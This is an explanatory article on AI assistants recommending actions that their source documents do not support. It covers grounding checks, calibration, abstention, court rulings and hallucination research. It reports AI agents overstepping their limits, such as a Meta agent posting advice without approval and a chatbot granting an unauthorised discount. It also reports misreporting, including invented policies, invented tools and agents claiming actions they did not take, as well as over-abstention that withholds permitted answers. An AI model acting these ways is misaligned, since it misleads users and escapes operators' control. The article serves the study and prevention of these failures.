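# Unsupported action recommendations from AI assistants: checking them against source documents and setting confidence thresholds

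## What counts as an unsupported action recommendation

An AI assistant makes an unsupported action recommendation when it tells a person or a program to do something that its source documents do not back. The source documents, also called the knowledge base, are the approved texts that the operator wants the assistant to answer from, such as a company's operating procedures, an airline's refund policy, or a hospital's treatment guidelines. A recommendation is unsupported even if only part of the action lacks backing, and even if the action would work.

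Suppose the disk on a database server is filling up, and the engineer on call asks an assistant what to do. The company has a runbook (a written procedure for a known fault) for a full disk, with three instructions: compress application logs older than 7 days, never delete transaction logs, and call the storage team if the disk stays above 90% full. The assistant answers, "Delete transaction logs older than 3 days, then restart the database."

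Application logs record what the programs on the server did, and the company can usually spare the old ones. Transaction logs record each change to the data, and the database needs them to recover after a crash. So the assistant has recommended the one thing that the runbook rules out. The 3-day limit isn't in the runbook either; the nearest figure is 7 days, for application logs. Nor does the runbook mention a restart, which is risky without transaction logs because many databases read them at startup to finish or undo interrupted work. The answer also leaves out the two things the engineer should have been told about, compression and the storage team.

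### How an assistant answers from documents

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages from the source documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. With a check and a threshold added, the sequence runs like this:

1. The engineer types a question, or a monitoring program sends one along with the alert.
2. A search program compares the question with the source documents, which the company has already cut into short passages, and picks the few that match best.
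3. The system puts those passages into the model's input next to the question, usually with an instruction to answer only from them.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. A verifier, which may be a second model or an ordinary program, compares the answer with the passages. This is the grounding check.
6. The system gives the recommendation a confidence score and compares the score with a threshold. Above the threshold it shows the recommendation, or carries it out. Below, it abstains.

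An assistant without safeguards ends at step 4. The instruction to answer only from the passages doesn't prevent the model from producing general advice about full disks that it learned in training.

Errors can also start in the search, before the model begins writing. If the search at step 2 returns a page about restarting databases and misses the runbook, the model cannot give the runbook's answer. Engineers call the retrieved passages "sufficient context" when they contain enough information to answer the question. A system can test for this before step 4 and also check the answer afterwards.

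Grounding checks commonly rely on entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true when the passage is. The rule about compressing application logs older than 7 days entails that a ten-day-old application log should be compressed, but it entails nothing about a five-day-old one, even if compressing that log would also be sensible. "Delete the logs" is a command, which can't be true or false, so the verifier has to test a statement behind it, such as "the procedure for a full disk includes deleting transaction logs". The runbook contradicts that statement. It doesn't mention the restart, and whoever runs the assistant must choose how to treat actions the documents don't mention. A company might let a shopping assistant offer harmless tips that appear in no document. For a production database, it is safer to treat unmentioned actions as unsupported, along with forbidden ones.

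A confidence score is a number meant to rank or estimate how likely a recommendation is to be right. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the recommendations are right, so that 80% of the recommendations scored at 80% are right. Scores can rank recommendations well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, recommendations scored at 95% might be right only 70% of the time, while those with lower scores are right even less often. An operator who reads such a 95% score as a probability will trust it too much.

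Abstention means withholding a recommendation. In the disk case, the assistant could abstain by replying that it found no procedure, asking whether anyone has compressed the application logs yet, or passing the alert to the storage team. Each of these leaves the work to a person. If the assistant receives 100 alerts and makes a recommendation for 70 of them, its coverage is 70%, and engineers handle the other 30 without its advice. Raising the threshold generally lowers coverage.

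### Supported, correct and effective

A recommendation can be "right" in three senses. It is supported if the source documents back it. It is correct if everything it states or assumes about the world is true, for example that the files are where the assistant says they are, that nothing still depends on them, and that the policy is still in force. It is effective if carrying it out achieves what the user wanted.

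The advice to delete old transaction logs shows that a recommendation can work and still be unsupported. Deleting the files may well free enough space to clear the alert within seconds, and someone who tested the assistant by watching only the disk gauge would record a success. But the advice breaks the runbook and rests on the false assumption that old transaction logs are disposable. The company might not find out until a crash some days later, when it tries to recover data and cannot. The advice counts as effective if the task is written as "get the disk below 90%", but not if it is written as "get the disk below 90% with the data still recoverable".

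Suppose the company moved its application logs to a separate disk last spring and nobody updated the runbook. If an assistant follows the runbook and recommends compressing the logs, its recommendation is supported, but it rests on a false premise and frees no space on the full disk. A grounding check will correctly pass the recommendation, because the verifier compares it with the documents and doesn't inspect the server. The error has to be fixed by updating the runbook.

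An unsupported recommendation can still be correct. An experienced engineer might see that someone has left a large, forgotten test file on the disk and that deleting it would solve the problem, even though the runbook doesn't mention test files. An assistant restricted to supported actions will withhold such advice, and will do so often when the documents cover little.

Support is a useful standard mainly because a system can test it before anyone acts. The source passages and the proposed action are both available as text, whereas correctness may depend on a machine's current state, and effectiveness often becomes clear only after someone acts. A supported action can also be traced to a person who approved the runbook and can answer for it. These are reasons to check support first, but support does not replace the other two standards, and a confidence score that is well calibrated for one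 standard can be badly wrong for another.

### What an action adds to a claim

A verifier can check the claim "transaction logs record changes to the data" against one sentence in a manual, but a recommended action has more parts to check. It has a target, such as a particular set of files on a particular server, and settings, such as an age limit of 3 days or 7. It usually has preconditions too. The runbook supports calling the storage team if the disk stays above 90% full after compression, so the same advice is premature if nobody has tried compression yet. The order of steps can also matter, because two documented steps can make a bad procedure if the assistant swaps them. Any of these elements can lack support while the rest are faithful, so a verifier has to check each one separately.

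Authority is easier to overlook, because an action may be possible and even sensible when the person or program about to take it has no permission to do so. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot issued a coupon code for 80% off after a customer had reportedly spent an hour talking it into ever larger discounts. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The story rests on that one post, so its details may be wrong. As described, the chatbot had no authority to grant discounts, and a check for false statements alone could have passed the coupon.

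If an assistant gets a fact wrong, a correction can undo much of the damage, provided it arrives before anyone relies on the error. An action can be harder to reverse. For example, an engineer can decompress a compressed log but can't recover a deleted one unless a copy exists elsewhere. This matters more when the assistant is an agent, a system that carries out steps itself, because no engineer checks the command before it runs.

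Factual claims can't always be clearly separated from action recommendations, because some leave the listener with only one obvious thing to do. Several of the recorded incidents involved claims of this kind.

### Incidents and liability

The best-documented public case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt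 booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

This fully qualifies as an action recommendation because it included a form to fill in, a deadline and a condition. The condition conflicted with the airline's page, because Air Canada offered bereavement fares but not to people who requested them after travelling.

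Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing, among other things, that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The link did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. On 14 February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

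Air Canada did not tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is weak evidence about language models in particular. It is better evidence about responsibility, because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not say what checks would have been enough.

The best-known case of an invented policy, which never went to court, involved Cursor, an AI code editor. In April 2025, Cursor users were being logged out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to customer support got a reply from "Sam", which Fortune identified as an AI bot, saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. One of these emails, quoted by eWeek from a Reddit post, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. No such policy existed. Cursor cofounder Michael Truell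 corrected the statement on Reddit and apologised. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he attributed the episode to AI hallucination and a fault in how the software managed sessions. The bot's message was worded as a factual claim, but for a customer with two computers it amounted to advice to stop using one of them or pay for a second subscription. Some users reportedly cancelled instead.

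On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify in a case about liability for its website chatbot, which had falsely described the company's two managing doctors as medical specialists. The company said the chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications. If so, the answers had no support in the source documents. Each answer also ended with an offer to book an appointment, so the false credential led directly to an action. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. After the complaint, the company had added an instruction to the chatbot and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, which the judges took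 as proof that it could have controlled the answers from the start. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. One of these had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The case concerned facts rather than actions, but it bears directly on grounding. Users could click on link symbols in the summary to see related pages (LG München I, 2026), but Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court found assertions in the summary that appeared nowhere in the cited pages. A citation next to a sentence therefore doesn't prove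 that the cited page supports it. The court also held that users' ability to cross-check the summary did not in itself release Google from liability.

DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and Hamm decisions may point towards something close to strict liability, where a company is liable for its chatbot's statements however careful it has been. That seems to go further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal based its decision on a lack of reasonable care. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026. But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

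The 2026 incident closest to the disk example happened inside Meta (OECD, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, 18 March 2026). According to The Information, which had seen the company's incident report, an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level (ITPro, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*), and stated that "no user data was mishandled".

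The news accounts do not include the advice itself or the documents the agent had to work from. They establish that the advice was inaccurate and had bad effects, but not whether a grounding check would have caught it. According to Futurism, Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself; a person had made them. Information Age reports that the company concluded engineers should keep a healthy scepticism about what agents advise. That puts the burden of checking on the employee who reads the advice, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* and the court in Munich both refused to put it on the public.

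## Why models recommend actions their sources do not support

Readers have to check more when an assistant's answers go beyond its documents more often. The broad measurements from 2026 cover answers to questions, not recommended actions, so they give only a rough idea of how often advice like "Delete transaction logs" goes beyond the documents.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 language models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding new items. The only documents available were a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025, which covered 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about things added to the wiki later, such as copper horse armor, so the correct response was to say that the information was missing. Each model answered without any wiki passages, then with five passages from a single search, and then with up to two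 more searches whenever it judged the passages insufficient.

| What the model had to work from | Admitted the gap (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped a great deal, but even with five passages the models failed to acknowledge that information was missing about 44% of the time. Asked how many points of protection copper horse armor gives, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without any passages, when the correct answer is 4. Qwen3 32B had passages about other kinds of horse armor, and answered that copper armor was not a recognized item and so would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as acknowledging missing information, because the model had no grounds for saying that the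 item didn't exist. An operations assistant that made the same error would tell an engineer that a newly installed server does not exist because no runbook lists it.

Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. But neither size nor release date was statistically significantly associated with admitting that information was missing, so waiting for a newer model isn't a reliable remedy. Cost limited the choice of models, and 20 of the 27 have publicly downloadable weights, so the averages may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

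The evidence from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, is mixed. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without documents. Anthropic reports that it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, for a slightly lower net score.

### Training that rewards guessing

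Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to be helpful and accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces false statements for ordinary statistical reasons, and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

Their account of pretraining compares writing with judging. Take all the plausible texts a model might produce, and divide them into a set of valid texts $V$ and a set of errors $E$. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The model serves as the judge. If it assigns a text a probability above $1/|E|$, that counts as accepting the text, and otherwise as rejecting it. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it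 valid"), and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the same model, when it writes, produces an error. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

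The bound follows from the two ways a judge can go wrong. It can accept errors. Every error it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time. It can also reject valid texts. If those make up a tenth of the training data, a calibrated model also places about a tenth of its probability on rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the right-hand side, with a factor of 2 because each kind of item makes up only half of the test. If the judge misclassifies 20% of the items and the two corrections come to 2 percentage points, at least 38% of the model's output is wrong.

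Misjudgement is hardest to avoid for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there exactly once. The 7-day limit in the disk runbook is also arbitrary, since nothing about logs or disks implies 7 days rather than 3 or 30. Because the limit is private, it probably isn't in any training data either. A model that has to produce an age limit without seeing the runbook can only offer a typical one, and "older than 3 days" looks like one.

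This part of the argument is strongest when the search has missed the runbook. If the runbook is in the input, the model can copy the 7, and the bound then depends on how well the model judges answers against that text, which may be very well. The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, output "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Post-training could push a model in that direction, but it would make the model less calibrated in the sense of $\delta$.

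Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on how models are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

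SWE-bench grades software changes by whether they pass a set of tests, which is close to grading an action by its effect. Suppose a developer trains an operations assistant on simulated disk faults and awards a point whenever the disk falls below 90% full. The assistant earns the point if it deletes the transaction logs, but nothing if it replies that no procedure applies and the storage team should take over. After enough such cases, it will have learned to delete the logs even when no procedure supports doing so.

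To remedy this, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target in their instructions and deduct points for wrong answers. Their argument establishes that an incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of the problem it causes. Developers can also train on rewards that differ from public benchmark scores.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried such a reward on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes better-rewarded answers more likely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored an amount $r$ that they varied. To maximise its reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$, which is 65% for $r = 0.3$.

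At that setting, wrong answers from Qwen3-4B (a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. But right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, because the model now declined 41% of the questions. It lost about 20 right answers for every 22 wrong ones it avoided. Abstaining at random would have removed about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the model showed some ability to tell them apart, but only a modest one. The Granite model, with 2 billion parameters, was right less than half the time to begin with, and at $r = 0.3$ it declined every question. Declining everything is sensible for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, but it makes the model useless. The test set held only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

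Open-ended mathematics problems resemble requests for advice more than multiple-choice questions do. On these problems, training with the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the model had rarely answered "I don't know" before training and so produced almost no abstentions to reward. When Jha and colleagues showed the model examples with "I don't know" as the answer before applying the reward, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

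Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in models that other groups had tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A company that used such a model with its runbooks would see fewer invented procedures, but the model would also pass engineers many more alerts that a runbook covered.

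### The choice between answering and abstaining

Part of the difficulty seems to be how a model uses information it already has. Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible opening. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest score among openings that start an answer with the highest score among openings that start an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that were sometimes unanswerable. The higher of the two scores predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

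The difference between the scores also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, the difference favored answering more strongly on the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to each component of the networks and looked for gates that stayed open or shut when pushed the other way. In a typical model, about 5% of the components governed the choice between answering and abstaining. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the balance. Moderately strengthening the later ones cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 41.5%. A small separate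 classifier, trained on the activity of the same components, did better. It reduced needless abstentions to 12.7% and made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own balance did, which shows that the components' activity contained usable information that the models' answers did not reflect.

In the disk case, this would matter if the search had missed the runbook. The network might contain clear signs that the passages didn't answer the question, even as the model began its answer with "Delete". The experiment doesn't cover a model that misreads a runbook it has been given, because the question is then answerable. The classifier worked on two models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters. The evidence for a much stronger model is less direct, but Anthropic reports that Opus 5 sounded certain of answers it was unsure of more often than the company had expected.

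### When the passages are not enough

Training explains why models are generally ready to answer, but what they recommend also depends heavily on the passages they receive. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the definition that much of this research now uses. A question $Q$ and a set of passages $C$ have sufficient context if and only if $Q$ has a plausible answer given the information in $C$. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that they don't provide.

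A passage can be on the same topic as a question without containing the information needed to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory housed room 404, supposedly the origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient. Similarly, for the full disk, a page on what transaction logs are and why they grow would closely match the engineer's question but give no procedure.

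A rater can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. When Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply it to 115 examples that people had labelled, the model agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The definition requires only a plausible answer, not a true one, so an out-of-date runbook satisfies it.

When Joren and colleagues gave models insufficient passages, the models often produced wrong answers instead of abstaining. They were still right 35–62% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some reflected errors in the automatic labels. In many cases, the model already had the answer from training, or the passages supplied one of the facts needed and the model filled in the rest from memory. For a general search assistant, these correct answers are a reason not to block every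 answer that lacks sufficient context, and they are why Joren and colleagues combine sufficiency with a confidence score. That reason does not apply to an assistant that may recommend only documented actions, because a procedure the model completed from memory counts as unsupported.

Adding passages also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when the passages contain the answer. But passages can also lead a model to answer when they don't contain enough information. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

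The Minecraft results seem to contradict this, because models admitted gaps more often with five passages than with none, but those results came from newer models and different questions. Joren and colleagues used questions with known answers, while Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only on questions that the wiki copy couldn't answer, and models very rarely abstained on these without passages. Further experiments by Thakur and colleagues fit the older finding better. Models admitted gaps less often when they were given ten passages instead of five, and when they could search again. GPT-OSS 120B, asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, correctly abstained after one search, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Similarly, an operations assistant that finds no runbook for one database could search again, find the runbook for a different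 database, and recommend its steps.

### Where the documents go wrong on the way to the model

Search failures account for many of these cases, but other faults can also occur before a model starts writing. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system from standard parts and ran it on documents from finance, law and medicine. It got 27% of the English questions wrong. The researchers reviewed 377 wrong answers by hand and recorded the earliest stage at which each one went wrong.

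In 77 cases the system had split the documents into passages badly, in 161 the search had failed, and in 46 a later ranking step had discarded a passage that the model needed. Only 93 errors, about a quarter, began with the model's own writing. The system was deliberately untuned, so the causes of error might be distributed differently in a carefully built one. When Leung and colleagues changed how the system split the documents and passed more passages to the model, the error rate fell to about 17%. But more passages have also been found to make models less likely to flag gaps, so someone running an assistant would have to measure both effects.

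Cutting a document in the wrong place can cause errors that are easy to miss when reading the original. In one of their examples, a text on typhoons, the key sentence says "the country" instead of "the Philippines". Once the system had separated that sentence from the one before it, the search no longer matched it to a question about the Philippines. The disk runbook could fail in the same way. If it says "Transaction logs grow quickly. Never delete them," and the cut falls between the two sentences, the model may receive the sentence about growth without the prohibition.

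A model can misread even the right passages. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a system was asked what sentences two courts had imposed on two defendants. It gave one defendant's sentence correctly but, in place of the other's, reported a right to appeal within 30 days. It had wrongly combined separate facts about the two people. The same sort of mistake in reading the runbook would apply the age limit for application logs to transaction logs, producing "Delete transaction logs older than 7 days". An engineer who half-remembers the runbook might well accept that because the 7 is familiar.

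Models can also treat missing information as a negative answer. When asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018, the system answered that it had raised none, although the documents didn't say. Similarly, if the runbook doesn't mention restarts, an assistant could tell the engineer that there is no restriction on restarting the database.

Another cause is reliance on memory, where the model fills a gap with general knowledge from training. Leung and colleagues' system had no figure for a company's total liabilities, so it calculated one by adding and subtracting an acquisition, a financing round and other sums, in a way that looked like accounting. In the disk answer, the restart is the part most likely to have come from memory, because restarting is common advice for a struggling server. The answer might cite the runbook even though the model took nothing from it.

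It is still unclear how common each of these mistakes is. Leung and colleagues used a language model to sort all 832 wrong answers by type, and it labelled far more as misreadings than as inventions. But its labels matched human labels only 40.3% of the time.

### Outdated and misleading passages

A wrong document is harder to deal with than a missing one because nothing in it shows that the right information is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of passages, and told them to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. In one condition, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan took the passage that contained the answer, replaced the key name or number with a plausible wrong one, and mixed it with four passages that didn't help.

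The models were instructed to check whether they had enough information to answer. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when they were given the altered passage. Of those latter answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were true. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference. The altered passage contained enough information to answer, so the models had followed the instructions reasonably well.

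Unlike these artificial errors, an outdated document was once true. But it is just as fluent and complete, so an instruction to abstain when information is missing gives the model no basis for rejecting it. If the company once allowed its engineers to delete transaction logs after 3 days, and the old runbook is still in the knowledge base, the assistant's bad advice could be an accurate reading of that runbook. The advice would then pass a grounding check against the passage.

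Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when its answer from the passages conflicted with its answer from memory. This cut the response rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also threw out many correct answers. It would be of little use for private procedures, since the model has no memory of the company's current runbook. A more practical defence is to remove superseded documents, or to attach dates and version numbers that the search can filter on.

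### Withholding advice that the model could have given

A strict instruction to use only the documents can also make a model withhold answers it could have given correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known subjects, with repeated runs. The instruction was to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise reply "Not enough information".

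The model was right in 77.6% of runs with passages from the normal search, and in 83.7% without passages, when it was told to answer from its own knowledge. Given three true passages on unrelated subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs, so it withheld many answers it could have given. In one case, the normal search missed the relevant passage for a question about which team Colin Kaepernick had played for. The model replied that it lacked information, though without passages it named the San Francisco 49ers. The comparison between normal search and no passages isn't exact because the instruction also changed, and the result comes from one small model and a few dozen questions.

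Whether this silence counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants. If an engineer asked how to clear the disk and the search returned three pages about printers, the assistant would be right to give no answer, because dangerous advice about transaction logs comes from general knowledge. But if the engineer only wanted the standard command for showing how full a disk is, silence would be irritating, and an engineer who encounters it often may stop using the assistant. An operator could reduce this problem by letting the assistant use general knowledge for commands that only display information, while requiring documents for commands that change something.

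Strictness doesn't protect against wrong documents either. Fasolino also altered places, numbers and negations in the passages. When Fasolino swapped a name or number, the model repeated the false value in about 15% of runs, and many of those answers also included a statement that the information was insufficient. A cautious phrase in an answer therefore doesn't mean that the rest of it is safe.

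### Pressure to act

Training can also push models that work as agents toward unsupported actions, because developers train them to complete tasks with tools, which are programs the model can call to look something up or change something. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools it doesn't have.

The test used 296 tools, each with requests that only that tool could fulfil. The model had either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the correct response was to say that the task was impossible. A second language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

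The central experiment used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on tool-use tasks. Both versions had the same data, rewards and settings, but one called tools directly and the other had to write out its reasoning before each call.

| Model | Invented a tool when it had none | Invented or misused a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Score on tool-use tasks |
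|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on tool use alone made the model somewhat more likely to invent tools, and training with reasoning made it do so almost every time. The rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools. The version trained with reasoning followed instructions almost as well as before, scoring 59.8% on a standard test, down from 62.4%.

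Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. The table fits that conclusion, but the version with reasoning also learned the tool-use tasks much better, so its extra inventions might come from having learned more thoroughly to call a tool. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that reached the same score with and without reasoning. The requests in the no-tool condition also named the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", so some of the inventions may come from going along with the user. An engineer who writes "run the cleanup script" when no such script exists would put the same pressure on an assistant.

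In the disk case, an agent that can only read logs might report that it deleted the old files and restarted the database when it did neither. If it has a command line, the same tendency to push for task completion could lead it to actually delete files. The runbook requires calling the storage team when compression isn't enough, but the agent may treat that call as a failure to finish the task.

When no tools were available, the effect was much smaller in Qwen3, a newer family in which users can switch reasoning on or off. The 8-billion-parameter model invented a tool in 4.1% of cases without reasoning and 5.4% with it, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 5.1% and 8.8%. When given an irrelevant tool, the models often misused it or invented another. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of these errors from 36.2% to 56.8% in the smaller model and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the larger one.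 This second situation is more realistic, because most working assistants have some tools.

Results for stronger models are more about abstention than invented tools. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which frontier models also failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem. In the Minecraft results, 13 models could be compared directly with reasoning on and off. Without passages, reasoning made 8 of them significantly less likely to admit they lacked information, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none more likely. Premise denials replaced many of these admissions. With five passages, the effect varied by model, so a company that runs its assistant on documents can't tell without testing whether reasoning will make such admissions more or less likely.

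Yin and colleagues also tried two fixes on their most affected model. Telling it not to use any tool it hadn't explicitly been given lowered the rate of invented tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses brought the rate down to 55.8%, but the model's score on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Fasolino's model, by contrast, followed a one-line instruction so strictly that it withheld answers it could have given. Both models were small and similar in size, so an operator can't tell how strongly such an instruction will affect a model until someone has tested it on that model.

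## Turning a recommendation into parts that can be checked

An instruction to stay within the documents works on some models and barely affects others, so an operator also needs a check outside the model. A recommendation such as "Delete transaction logs older than 3 days, then restart the database" is hard to check as a whole because one verdict would have to cover both actions, the age limit and the order of the steps. It is easier to check as a structured proposal, which is a form with one entry per step. Each entry records the action, its target, settings and preconditions, its place in the order, who may authorise it, and the passage the assistant relied on.

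The rewriting goes as follows:

1. Make a separate entry for each thing the recommendation tells someone to do, and keep the original sentence beside the entries.
2. Fill in the fields from the recommendation alone. If it gives no precondition, leave that field empty, because borrowing one from the runbook would repair the advice before anyone had checked it.
3. Have the assistant quote the passage it relied on, and let a program confirm that those words occur in the document.
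4. Compare each field with the documents and mark it supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
5. Read the documents for required steps that the recommendation left out.

The table does this for the two steps in the bad advice and, for comparison, for a step that the runbook backs.

| Part | First step | Second step | A step the runbook backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Delete transaction logs: contradicted | Restart the database: not mentioned | Compress application logs: supported |
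| Settings | Older than 3 days: not mentioned | None | Older than 7 days: supported |
| Preconditions | None given | Deletion has finished: not mentioned | Disk is full: supported |
| Order | First: not mentioned | After the deletion: not mentioned | Before calling the storage team: supported |
| Who may authorise it | Engineer on call: not mentioned | Engineer on call: not mentioned | Engineer on call: not mentioned |
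| Passage relied on | None cited | None cited | The compression instruction: supported |

Action and target share a row because the runbook forbids only the combination. A program that looked up "delete" and "transaction logs" separately might find nothing wrong with either. The runbook also doesn't say who may authorise even the good step, so that has to be checked in the company's permission records. The table can't show what the advice omits, so the fifth step is needed to find the missing compression and the missing call to the storage team.

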